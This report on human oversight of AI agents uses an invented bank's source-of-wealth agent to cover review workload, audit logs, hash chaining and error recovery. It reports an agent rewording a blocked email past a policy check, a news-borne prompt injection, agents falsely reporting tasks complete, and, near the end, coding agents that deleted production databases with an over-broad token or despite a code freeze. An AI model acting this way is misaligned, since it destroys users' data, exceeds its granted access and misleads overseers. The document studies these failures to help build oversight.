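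*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested another remedy in a randomised trial. 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One randomly chosen group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. The rating combined the judgements of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

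Both groups received the wrong advice, so the result measures the value of the warnings, not the harm from the errors. The interval is wide, so the benefit could also be small. The bank's nearest equivalent to these warnings is its second model's list of important facts that the memo omits. Listing a specific omission gives the officer something to look up, whereas a green light on a faulty memo could discourage checking.

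Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, written or visual explanations of an AI system's decisions do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. IMDA's case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, presents match scores and reasons for rankings as ways to help people review effectively. They may help, but a persuasive reason for a bad ranking could make a reviewer more likely to accept it. A link to the page that supports a claim is safer, because the reviewer can check the claim against the source.

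### When less human review did no visible harm

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, while the share that the company later reversed stayed flat.

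Human review could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

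This is evidence against the idea that reducing human review always lets more bad work through. Some of the company's earlier reviews may have caught little, and automated review may have replaced some of the others. But a company reverses a change only when someone notices a problem and decides that reversing the change is the best fix. He and colleagues call these measures coarse, and an error that makes code harder to maintain might not show up in them for years.

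The bank has even less reason to rely on visible failures, because it rarely learns that it has refused an honest client. A low number of reversed decisions would be poor evidence that it could safely cut its reviews.

### How many faulty files the officers can catch

The officers have 480 hours to review 1,000 files. That is enough at 20 minutes a file, which takes 333 hours, but not at 40 minutes, which takes 667. If the automatic checks had no effect, 96 of the files would be faulty. Officers who caught 70% of those would stop about 67 and let about 29 through.

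The 70% is an assumption, and the experiments above suggest it may be too high. If officers caught 45% of the faulty files, close to the accuracy of the very experienced radiologists when the advice was wrong, about 53 faulty files would pass. If they caught 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, 83 would pass. Reviewing a memo with its sources at hand differs from both of those tasks, so the bank has to measure how many faulty files its own officers catch.

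It can also spend the same hours differently. Suppose a 40-minute review catches 90% of faulty files and a 15-minute review catches 50%. Suppose also that the bank can identify the 300 riskiest files, and that these contain 60 of the 96 faulty ones. The options then compare as follows:

| Review plan | Officers' hours | Faulty files that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files for 20 minutes | 333 | 29 |
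| A random 300 for 40 minutes, the rest unreviewed | 200 | 70 |
| The riskiest 300 for 40 minutes, the rest unreviewed | 200 | 42 |
| The riskiest 300 for 40 minutes, the rest for 15 | 375 | 24 |

Leaving files unreviewed saves the most time but lets the most errors through. It would also conflict with the coming EU requirement for meaningful human intervention in decisions about clients. The last plan is the best of the four, although part of its advantage comes from using 42 more hours than the first.

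That plan also depends on sorting the files well. If the 300 files ranked riskiest contained only a proportional share of the errors, about 36 faulty files would pass, which is worse than giving every file 20 minutes. The bank should sort by the client's documents and the registry results, not by the memo, because a memo that omits three holding companies makes a complicated file look simple. The officers should also give a few randomly chosen low-risk files the full 40 minutes to find out what the sorting misses.

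The plan leaves 105 hours for everything else. If the agent stopped early on 100 of the riskiest files and each then took 90 minutes instead of 40, the extra work would take 83 of those hours. The bank therefore needs a rule that it will take on fewer files in busy months instead of shortening the reviews. Automatic checks help more than either measure. If they reduced the number of faulty files from 96 to 28, officers with a 70% catch rate would let about eight through. The number could be higher, because errors the checks miss may also be harder for people to see.

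### Telling a good agent from a rubber stamp

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's work and how long they take. A low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything, and quick responses may indicate automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

None of these signs is conclusive. Reviewers rarely override a very good agent because there is little to correct. A quick approval may come from an expert with a simple file, and a slow one from someone who left the file open while doing something else. A reviewer who stands out from the others may be the only one paying attention. If the bank set a target for overrides, officers could meet it with trivial edits such as changing commas, so the bank should count only corrections that change a claim's label or add a missing fact.

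The bank can distinguish the two explanations by planting memos with known errors in the normal queue and counting how many the officers catch. It can then estimate the number of faulty memos by dividing the number that officers corrected by their catch rate. Suppose officers correct 20 memos in a month, an override rate of 2%. If they catch 70% of the planted errors, there were probably about 29 faulty memos, and nine got through. If they catch only 20%, there were probably about 100, and 80 got through.

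As with tests of the checking model, invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the bank should reuse real errors from closed files, including omissions. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. If officers catch 35 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 56% to 81%. Twenty tests a month can reveal a collapse in attention, but each of the four officers would see only about five, too few to show much about any one of them.

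Officers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which memos are tests. Software must withdraw each test memo before it can affect a client. The results are most useful for changing the review process. If most officers miss the same omitted company, the bank should change what the screen shows before it blames anyone.

### Article 14 and the problem of blame

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

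- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The provider builds some of these measures into the system, and the deployer carries out others. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it. For most remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

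The invented bank's agent is not in the high-risk class, so these articles do not apply to it. They still describe reasonably well what its officers need, but neither sets a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate, which is a large gap. A deployer could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and still assign them more cases than anyone could examine.

Critics object that oversight of this kind protects the organisation more than the public. When something goes wrong, the organisation can blame the person who approved the action, even if that person had no realistic chance of catching the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

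If 29 faulty files pass each month under the 20-minute plan, as the bank's own figures suggest, each of the four officers approves about seven of them. The bank can predict this before anyone opens a file, so treating each of those approvals as personal negligence would punish officers for a result the bank had planned for.

This objection is a good argument against nominal oversight, but removing the officers would leave clients with less protection. It would be better to hold someone responsible for the conditions of review. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal who sets an agent's terms must answer for what the agent does, even when the principal is not at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions. At the bank, the head of compliance sets the workload, the screen and the deadlines, and should answer for the errors those choices make likely. An officer should answer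 for failing to take reasonable steps, such as opening the documents before approving the memo.

### The invented bank's entries

The figures in these entries are invented, and the bank will revise the review times once it has measured its own catch rates.

| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | The assigned compliance officer, who has practised on past memos with real errors. The officer can return a memo or extend a deadline without a relationship manager's consent. |
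| Review time | 40 minutes for the 300 riskiest files and 15 minutes for the rest. Software sorts the files by the client's documents and registry results, not by the memo. |
| Random check | Each month, 20 lower-risk files also get the full 40 minutes. |
| Workload limit | 480 hours a month. If the queue would exceed this, the bank postpones new files and does not shorten reviews. |
| Order of review | For the riskiest files, the officer lists the main sources of wealth from the documents before opening the memo. The screen then shows unresolved questions and the second model's list of omissions. |
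| Checkpoints | The finished memo, as well as the client requests and report purchases that already need approval. An alert goes to an officer if the number of registry queries is below a third or above three times the median for similar files. |
| Form of approval | Approving and returning a memo take the same number of clicks. Either decision on a high-risk file needs a written reason. |
| What an approval covers | One version of one memo and its evidence, or one request or purchase with exact details. Any change requires a new approval. |
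| No reviewer available | The agent does not take the action and the file waits. The bank never treats the delay as a reason to refuse the client. |
| Planted errors | 20 test memos a month, based on real errors. If officers catch fewer than 70% over three months, compliance changes the review process and reduces the number of files until the rate recovers. |
| Override rate and response time | Compliance reviews both monthly, alongside the planted-error results. Neither is a target or affects an officer's pay. |
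| Responsibility | The head of compliance answers for workload, training and the design of the review. Officers answer for following it. |

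## Designing the audit log

An audit log is a retained record from which someone can reconstruct what an agent did and on what basis. Suppose the invented bank refuses a client in March, and the client complains in September. By then the officer has reviewed well over a thousand other files, the registry may have changed, and the bank may have moved to another version of the model. The bank can therefore explain the refusal only from the records it kept.

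### From questions to fields

People who consult a log usually want to know seven things, which determine most of its fields:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Principal, user, and an identifier for the request |
| Under what authority? | The agent's own identity and credentials, the version of the policy in force, and the result of each permission check |
| What did the agent see? | Each document and search result, with its source and date; the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
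| What did it do? | Every tool call with its inputs, result and time, including failed and blocked calls |
| What changed? | The record held by the system that the agent acted on |
| Who approved? | The reviewer, the exact version approved, the time and any written reason |
| Who relied on the result? | Each person or system that received it, what they decided and any later correction |

Every log entry for the same job should include the request's identifier. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside service and gets sensitive data. If the log records this call without linking it to the first agent's request, an auditor can see which agent made the call but not who is responsible for it.

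A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the bank requires an officer's approval before the agent orders a paid report, and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues call the answer "undecidable". They also warn about entries with too little detail to be useful, such as one that records a database query without its wording or the data it returned.

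The log should also record failed attempts. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the rule. The log also needs markers at the start and end of each phase of the work. Without them, a missing entry for the insolvency search could mean either that the agent skipped the search or that the software failed to record it.

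Recording the policy version helps an investigator tell whether a rule was broken or missing. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) imagine an assistant at a financial firm that reads a news item containing hidden instructions and drafts an email telling a client to wire money. A manager sends it. The logs show the whole chain of events, but the firm had never written a rule against turning news content into recommendations, so its software had no such rule to enforce.

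### The agent's account and the authoritative record

Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record, which comes from the system that carried out the action. They also distinguish what the agent attempted from what that system made permanent. In their fictional bank, an agent's "payment sent" entry does not count as a completed payment until software has matched it to the payment system's result.

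This invented log entry from the source-of-wealth agent shows both differences:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | File 0731, entry 42 |
| Acting for | Head of compliance; officer 3 assigned |
| Versions | Model 4, prompt 12, draft-folder tool 3, policy 7 |
| Attempted | Save memo version 3, which adds a registry entry about the 2016 sale |
| Agent's account | "Memo version 3 saved" |
| Draft folder's record | Request timed out at 14:02; latest version is 2 |
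| Committed | Nothing |
| Relied on | Officer 3 opened version 2 at 15:10 and refused the client |

The officer never received the registry entry, but someone who read only the agent's account would conclude that the officer had ignored it. The bank can prevent this delivery error, as well as explain it, by having software read the memo back from the folder before the officer's screen displays it.

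Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply the same idea to the claims that organisations make about their agents. "A person approves every external email" is too vague to check. Zhao and colleagues would first specify the policy and its version, the emails and dates it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. In their constructed example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each email through an authorisation server, which issues permissions. Three of the emails show what can go wrong:

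- The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, and the mail gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log holds no permission for it. This one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For another email, the agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can determine whether the email broke the policy, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.
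- The gateway delivered a fourth email where the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent it, but so may a person who shares the agent's account.

One exception disproves such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that records from the agent and the team that runs it cannot provide this evidence, because those records would look the same whether a violation was left out or never happened.

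### Recording conclusions

An action has a system that can confirm it, but a conclusion usually doesn't. When the bank's agent decides that one of two companies with similar names belonged to the client, no registry holds a record of that decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that each consequential choice come with five components: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and its grounds, and a falsifier, which is the evidence or change that would cause the recommendation to be revised. The convention is called ORRCF. For the two companies, the record might be:

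| Component | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Options | A: the company registered in 2009. B: the company registered in 2011. C: leave the identity unresolved. |
| Recommendation | A |
| Rationale | A's registered address matches the one in the sale contract, and B's does not. |
| Confidence | Moderate, because the contract gives no registration number. |
| Falsifier | A tax return or bank statement that gives B's registration number would reverse the choice. Evidence that both companies used the address would reopen it. |

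The falsifier is the most useful component for an auditor because it can be compared with the file. If the file already contained a tax return with B's number, the agent missed it. The falsifier is also the easiest component to fill in badly. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from live use of the convention, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead of the evidence that would reveal a mistake. A falsifier such as "If this is wrong, the officer loses a day" doesn't help an auditor check the choice of company.

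A stated reason can also help people find mistakes before they act on them. One record for software that Lumbroso maintains recommended switching off a setting by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off by default since 2022. The recommendation was withdrawn, and the record includes both the mistake and the correction. This is only one case, and the convention of stating reasons may not have led the collaborator to the mistake, but an instruction without a reason would have given the collaborator less to check.

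People's decisions need recorded reasons as much as agents' decisions do. Lumbroso discusses research on sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a tick-box recommendation, based on a risk score, to divert some offenders from prison. Judges could follow or ignore it without giving a reason, as long as the sentence stayed within an expanded guideline range. They gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Only a later statistical study revealed the pattern, and nobody could recover the grounds for a particular sentence. Requiring reasons might not have reduced the disparity, since people can rationalise a decision they have already made, but an auditor could have examined them.

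### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but logging this text may not capture why the model gave its answer. The model generates the reasoning just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the text includes whatever influenced the result. Lumbroso cites two studies from 2023. One found that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that drove its answer. The other measured faithfulness by altering the reasoning and observing whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the original reasoning probably didn't produce it.

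Those experiments used older models, but Yang's experiment with alcohol and vaccination data is a reason for the same caution about 2026 models. A justification for the mistaken adjustment could look equally sensible under either label. Yang found the label's influence by comparing runs, which an auditor who has only one run's explanation could not do.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding faults. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested an agent that filled in social assistance applications, it often included personal details the application did not need. According to IMDA, the agent's reasoning showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had been given. This gave the testers a specific instruction to try. Deployers can keep this reasoning for debugging if they label it as the agent's account and never use it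 as the only support for a conclusion. Cuneo and colleagues do not require deployers to keep hidden reasoning.

### Hash chaining

A log is poor evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels: none, append-only storage (which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries), hash chaining, and digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is rarely a good reason to omit this protection.

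A hash is a short value that software calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian built a simple version that starts from a fixed value (*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026). The chain below uses a toy formula to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Each entry's content has an invented code, and the entry's hash is the last three digits of (7 × the previous hash + the code).

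| Entry | Code | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent searches for the company | 214 | 500 (fixed start) | 714 |
| 2. Registry returns "failed" | 585 | 714 | 583 |
| 3. Agent marks the sale "not established" | 302 | 583 | 383 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "no match", which has the code 586, the entry's hash should be 584. The log still has 583, so the check fails. If the person also corrects that hash, entry 3 fails the check, because 7 × 584 + 302 ends in 390 and not 383. With this toy formula, it is easy to find different content with the same hash, so real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly do this.

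Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash after the change, or delete the last entry, and the chain will verify. To expose this, the deployer has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, suggests storage that blocks overwriting or a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain. The bank could simply send the hash to its external auditor every hour. Each of these methods reveals only the hash, so the clients' information can stay private.

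### Why the log needs a second writer

Hash chains protect log entries from later changes but don't ensure that the entries were accurate when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Hearsay*. They made the software running one agent omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Records can also have gaps when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs.

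Careful reading is a poor remedy. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked three models and a panel of people to judge whether each record had been altered:

| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

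Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues used separate software to log everything that passed between the agent and the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. In a test where they fixed the comparison rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier version of the rules had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so a deployer should expect to spend time adjusting its own rules. All the tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes.

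None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so deployers have to add one themselves. The invented bank already has most of the parts, since its registry tool and draft folder keep their own logs. It needs to put those logs under the control of a different team from the one that runs the agent, and compare them with the agent's log. The comparison shows which actions the agent left out of its log and which entries it may have invented.

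### Access, retention and sampling

A complete log is also a risk to the people in it. The bank's log would contain the finances of clients, relatives and namesakes, many of whom don't know it exists. The EU's GDPR requires data minimisation, which means an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. But an investigator wants to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which detail someone will dispute.

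A deployer can reduce this conflict by storing references instead of copies. The bank already keeps each client's documents in the client's file, so the log needs only a document's identifier and hash. But the registry may change, so the bank has to save the registry results the agent saw.

When the log does need personal data, *aiAuthZ* separates it from the chain. The system encrypts the sensitive content and calculates each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the content. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was. However, someone could recover a date of birth from a plain content hash by hashing every possible date until one matches. Adding a secret key to the content hash calculation, and destroying the key when the content expires, prevents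 this.

The log should have narrower permissions than the agent's other data. The agent can add entries but not read entries for other files, and the people whose work the log covers can't edit it. IMDA recommends making it impossible to delete records of failures, which people have the most reason to remove.

Sampling saves storage, but it suits only some records. If the bank kept full records for a random 10% of files, there would be a 90% chance that the full record for any disputed file was missing. Cuneo and colleagues allow sampling for monitoring quality but not for required payment records. IMDA similarly advises prioritizing high-risk activities, such as database changes and financial transactions. A busy service could keep the essential fields for every case and the full text of prompts and replies for only a sample.

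### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules are among the postponed duties for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, they set separate requirements for designing the system and for storing its logs.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The article lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

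Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the same rule for deployers. Financial institutions regulated by EU financial services law must keep these logs as part of the documentation already required under that law.

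Six months is short for many disputes. The client in the opening example complained after six months, and a bank that deleted its logs on the first permitted day might have had nothing left to examine. The Act also leaves most deployers to choose which fields to log. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

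### Where technical standards stand

Standards may fill some of that gap, but the main ones were still drafts in September 2026:

| Document | Coverage | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the EU AI Act, including events for deployers to monitor | Under approval |
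| AI Identity Management System, from the Internet Engineering Task Force | Agents' identities and permissions, with minimum audit fields | First working-group draft |

VDE, a German standards and technology association, says the European draft is intended for harmonisation under the Act. Once the EU formally recognises a harmonised standard, regulators presume that systems following it meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as designed for use with a risk management system. Deployers will therefore still have to decide which events matter.

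The identity draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but, as Zhao and colleagues note, not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that satisfies the draft could therefore be no help in a dispute over who received a document.

IMDA suggests connecting agents to existing monitoring software through standards such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request moves through a system. AWS's *Design principles* recommends a single trace that covers reasoning steps, tool calls, memory and handovers between agents. A common format makes logs easier to search and combine, but any fields the deployer didn't record will still be missing.

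### The reconstruction test

The most direct way to test a log is to ask someone who took no part in the work to explain one disputed case using only the log. At the bank, an internal auditor would try to answer the seven questions about a refused client. The bank would then compare the answers with the original documents and the other systems' records. If the auditor can't tell why the agent chose one company over another, the bank has found a missing field before a court or regulator does.

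A good explanation is still weak evidence that the log is accurate. In *Hearsay*, models correctly named the fault a coding agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were poor at noticing altered records. The bank should also delete or change entries in a copy of the log and check that its comparison with the other systems' records catches the changes.

Lumbroso proposes a harder version of the test for recorded choices. First, a reader who has only the record predicts whether a stated change to the task would alter the choice. Then the same version of the model does both the original task and the changed one without seeing the record. With the two companies, the tester could add a tax return that gives B's registration number. From the record, the reader should predict that the agent will switch to B. The tester would also make a change that should have no effect, such as renaming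 a file.

If the agent keeps choosing A despite the tax return, the falsifier may have had no bearing on its choice. If it switches after the tester renames a file, something missing from the record may have influenced it. Either result could also come from ordinary variation between runs, so the tester has to run each version of the case several times. Lumbroso has not yet run the test on any case. The test works only while the supplier still offers the model version that made the choice, so the bank should test a sample of choices before the supplier retires each version.

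### The invented bank's entries

The bank applies the strictest rules to the fields it would need in a dispute. All figures are invented.

| Checklist line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fields | Those in the seven-question table, for every file. Each entry carries the file's identifier, and each phase has a start and end marker. |
| Second record | The registry tool, draft folder and approval system keep their own logs, which the IT security team controls. Software compares them with the agent's log before an officer sees the memo. |
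| Attempted and committed | Separate fields. An action counts as complete only when the system that carried it out confirms it. |
| Conclusions | An ORRCF record for every choice that would have changed a claim's label. Officers write the reason for each refusal and what evidence would have changed it. |
| Written reasoning | Kept for 90 days for debugging and labelled as the agent's account. Never cited as evidence in a memo. |
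| Tamper evidence | Hash chain, with the latest hash sent to the external auditor every hour. |
| If logging fails | The agent stops, and the file waits. |
| Access | Compliance and internal audit can read the log. Nobody can edit it, and the system records each time someone opens it. |
| Retention | Essential fields and saved registry results: as long as anti-money-laundering law requires for the client's file. Full prompts and replies: 12 months, then erased without breaking the chain. |
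| Sampling | None for the first 12 months, since 1,000 files a month is a manageable number. |
| EU AI Act | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not apply to the agent's present use. The bank will check the final standards when they appear. |
| Reconstruction test | Each quarter, an internal auditor explains four refused files from the log alone, with two hours for each. Any question that the auditor can't answer leads to a change in the fields. |
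| Alteration test | Each quarter, IT security changes 20 entries in a copy of the log. The comparison must catch at least 19. |

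## Planning how errors are found, reversed and appealed

A log can help prove that a memo was wrong, but by then an officer may have refused a client because of it. Before release, the team should therefore plan seven steps for dealing with an error:

1. Detect it.
2. Stop the agent from repeating it.
3. Contain the faulty output, for example by locking memos that nobody has opened yet.
4. Find everyone who relied on that output.
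5. Correct the records and reconsider the decisions based on them.
6. Compensate people for harm that a correction cannot undo.
7. Change the system so that the error does not recur.

Each step needs an owner, a time limit and a test. The time limit for stopping the agent should depend on how fast it works. The invented bank's agent handles about 48 files per working day, so if the bank takes an hour to stop it, about six more files could contain the same error. If the bank waits a week for a meeting to decide, the number could reach 240. The best test is a drill, since a stop button that nobody has pressed may not work.

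### Staging, snapshots and compensation

Errors are easiest to reverse before they take effect. With staging, software holds the agent's changes until someone releases them, as the bank's draft folder does with memos.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state that people can restore later. Restoring it erases any legitimate work done since it was taken, and cannot undo anything outside the system. If an agent emails a customer after the snapshot, restoring the database deletes the record of that email, so the agent may send it again. Wang and colleagues cite security research that produced double payments in this way. The list of completed outside actions must therefore be stored separately from the snapshot.

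A compensating transaction, such as a refund or a corrected letter, is a new action that offsets one that can't be undone. It rarely restores the original situation completely. For example, a customer who gets a refund for a double charge may still have paid an overdraft fee.

Agents can do further damage when they improvise a recovery. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 143 cases in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of them, the agent's next actions caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Twenty of these agents repeated an action, four destroyed existing data and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs used older or small models in a simulated shopping application, so the rate may not apply to current agents. The variety of harm still matters for detection, because a rule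 that flagged repeated actions found 75% of the duplicates in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm.

The team should write the compensating action for each tool before release. If it can't think of one, it should treat the tool's action as irreversible and require approval.

### A payment that times out

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, give the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service charges the account, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, which means that the result is unknown, not that the payment failed. The request may also have never arrived, or the service may still be processing it. The total charge depends on which of these happened and how the agent responds:

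| Agent's response | Request never arrived | Payment went through | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a new request | $1,200 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gives up and reports failure | $0 | $1,200, with a false report | $1,200, with a false report |
| Checks at once and pays again if it finds nothing | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Repeats the request with its original idempotency key | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

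An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended action. A service that supports these keys carries out each labeled action at most once and returns the original result for any repeated request. Using an idempotency key is the only response in the table that works in all three situations.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before trying again. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Waiting longer before checking was a poor substitute for idempotency keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes. In a test with four models, offering keys for every action cut the overall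 duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

The frontier models duplicated more actions when they had a reliable way to look up the result (28%) than when they had no way to do so (13%), because without one they usually asked a person. The agents were also poor at reporting duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

Ordinary software should create the idempotency key, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a small model that wrote its own keys gave the same action a new key when it retried. Deriving the key from the content of the request has the opposite problem, because two legitimate orders for the same product get the same key and look like one order.

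A key also has no effect if the service doesn't check it. Only three of the 12 services in the main test by Sah and colleagues used keys to detect repeats. For services without them, *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, has a sensible default that lets software repeat a search after a short wait but requires it to check the status of the original request before repeating a submission. If the status is still unclear, a person should contact the supplier.

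### Removing a false item from memory

Deleting a false statement from an agent's memory leaves behind whatever the agent concluded from it. Suppose an agent has stored "the client's company became insolvent in 2015", which is true of a different company. The agent has concluded that the client could not have sold the company in 2016, and therefore that the client's wealth is unexplained. It has also written a summary that mentions "a history of insolvency". Deleting the stored statement leaves both conclusions and the summary in place.

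Wang and colleagues propose that memory should record which conclusions depend on each item, so that a changed fact invalidates them. With those links, the team can correct the memory in four steps:

1. Mark the false item as withdrawn, so that the agent can't use it but an auditor can still see it.
2. Follow the links to every conclusion that depends on it, including those in other agents' memories.
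3. Keep a conclusion only if other evidence supports it, and work out the rest again.
4. Record why the item was wrong, so that the next search does not restore it.

After deleting a false item, the team needs to rewrite summaries from the remaining items, because a single sentence in a summary may combine several facts. To test the result, the team can compare the agent's answers with those of a copy that never received the false item. If the developer used the item to train the model, deleting it will not remove its influence, and the developer may have to return to an earlier version of the model.

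### Why correcting a record does not reverse a decision

Correcting a memo takes minutes, but the refusal based on it stands until someone changes it. The officer may not know about the correction, and the client may already have lost a house purchase that depended on the account. Bassett, a consultant who writes about AI agents in insurance, asks at the design stage whether the organisation can roll back an agent's output "along with any resultant activity". That is the right question, but some of that activity is outside the organisation's control.

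The plan therefore has to list decisions as well as records. For each affected decision, someone must tell the decision-maker what changed, have the decision made again and inform the person it concerns. The second decision may be the same as the first if the other reasons for it are sufficient without the false fact.

### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder said that a single request deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

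Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a deletion request. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard, which people normally used, delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but requests sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately.

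Railway initially indicated it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but later restored it, apparently in full. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to review how it explains each token's access.

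In a similar incident in July 2025, the software company Replit's agent deleted a production database, which holds an application's live data, during a coding experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but no software enforced it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and production, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

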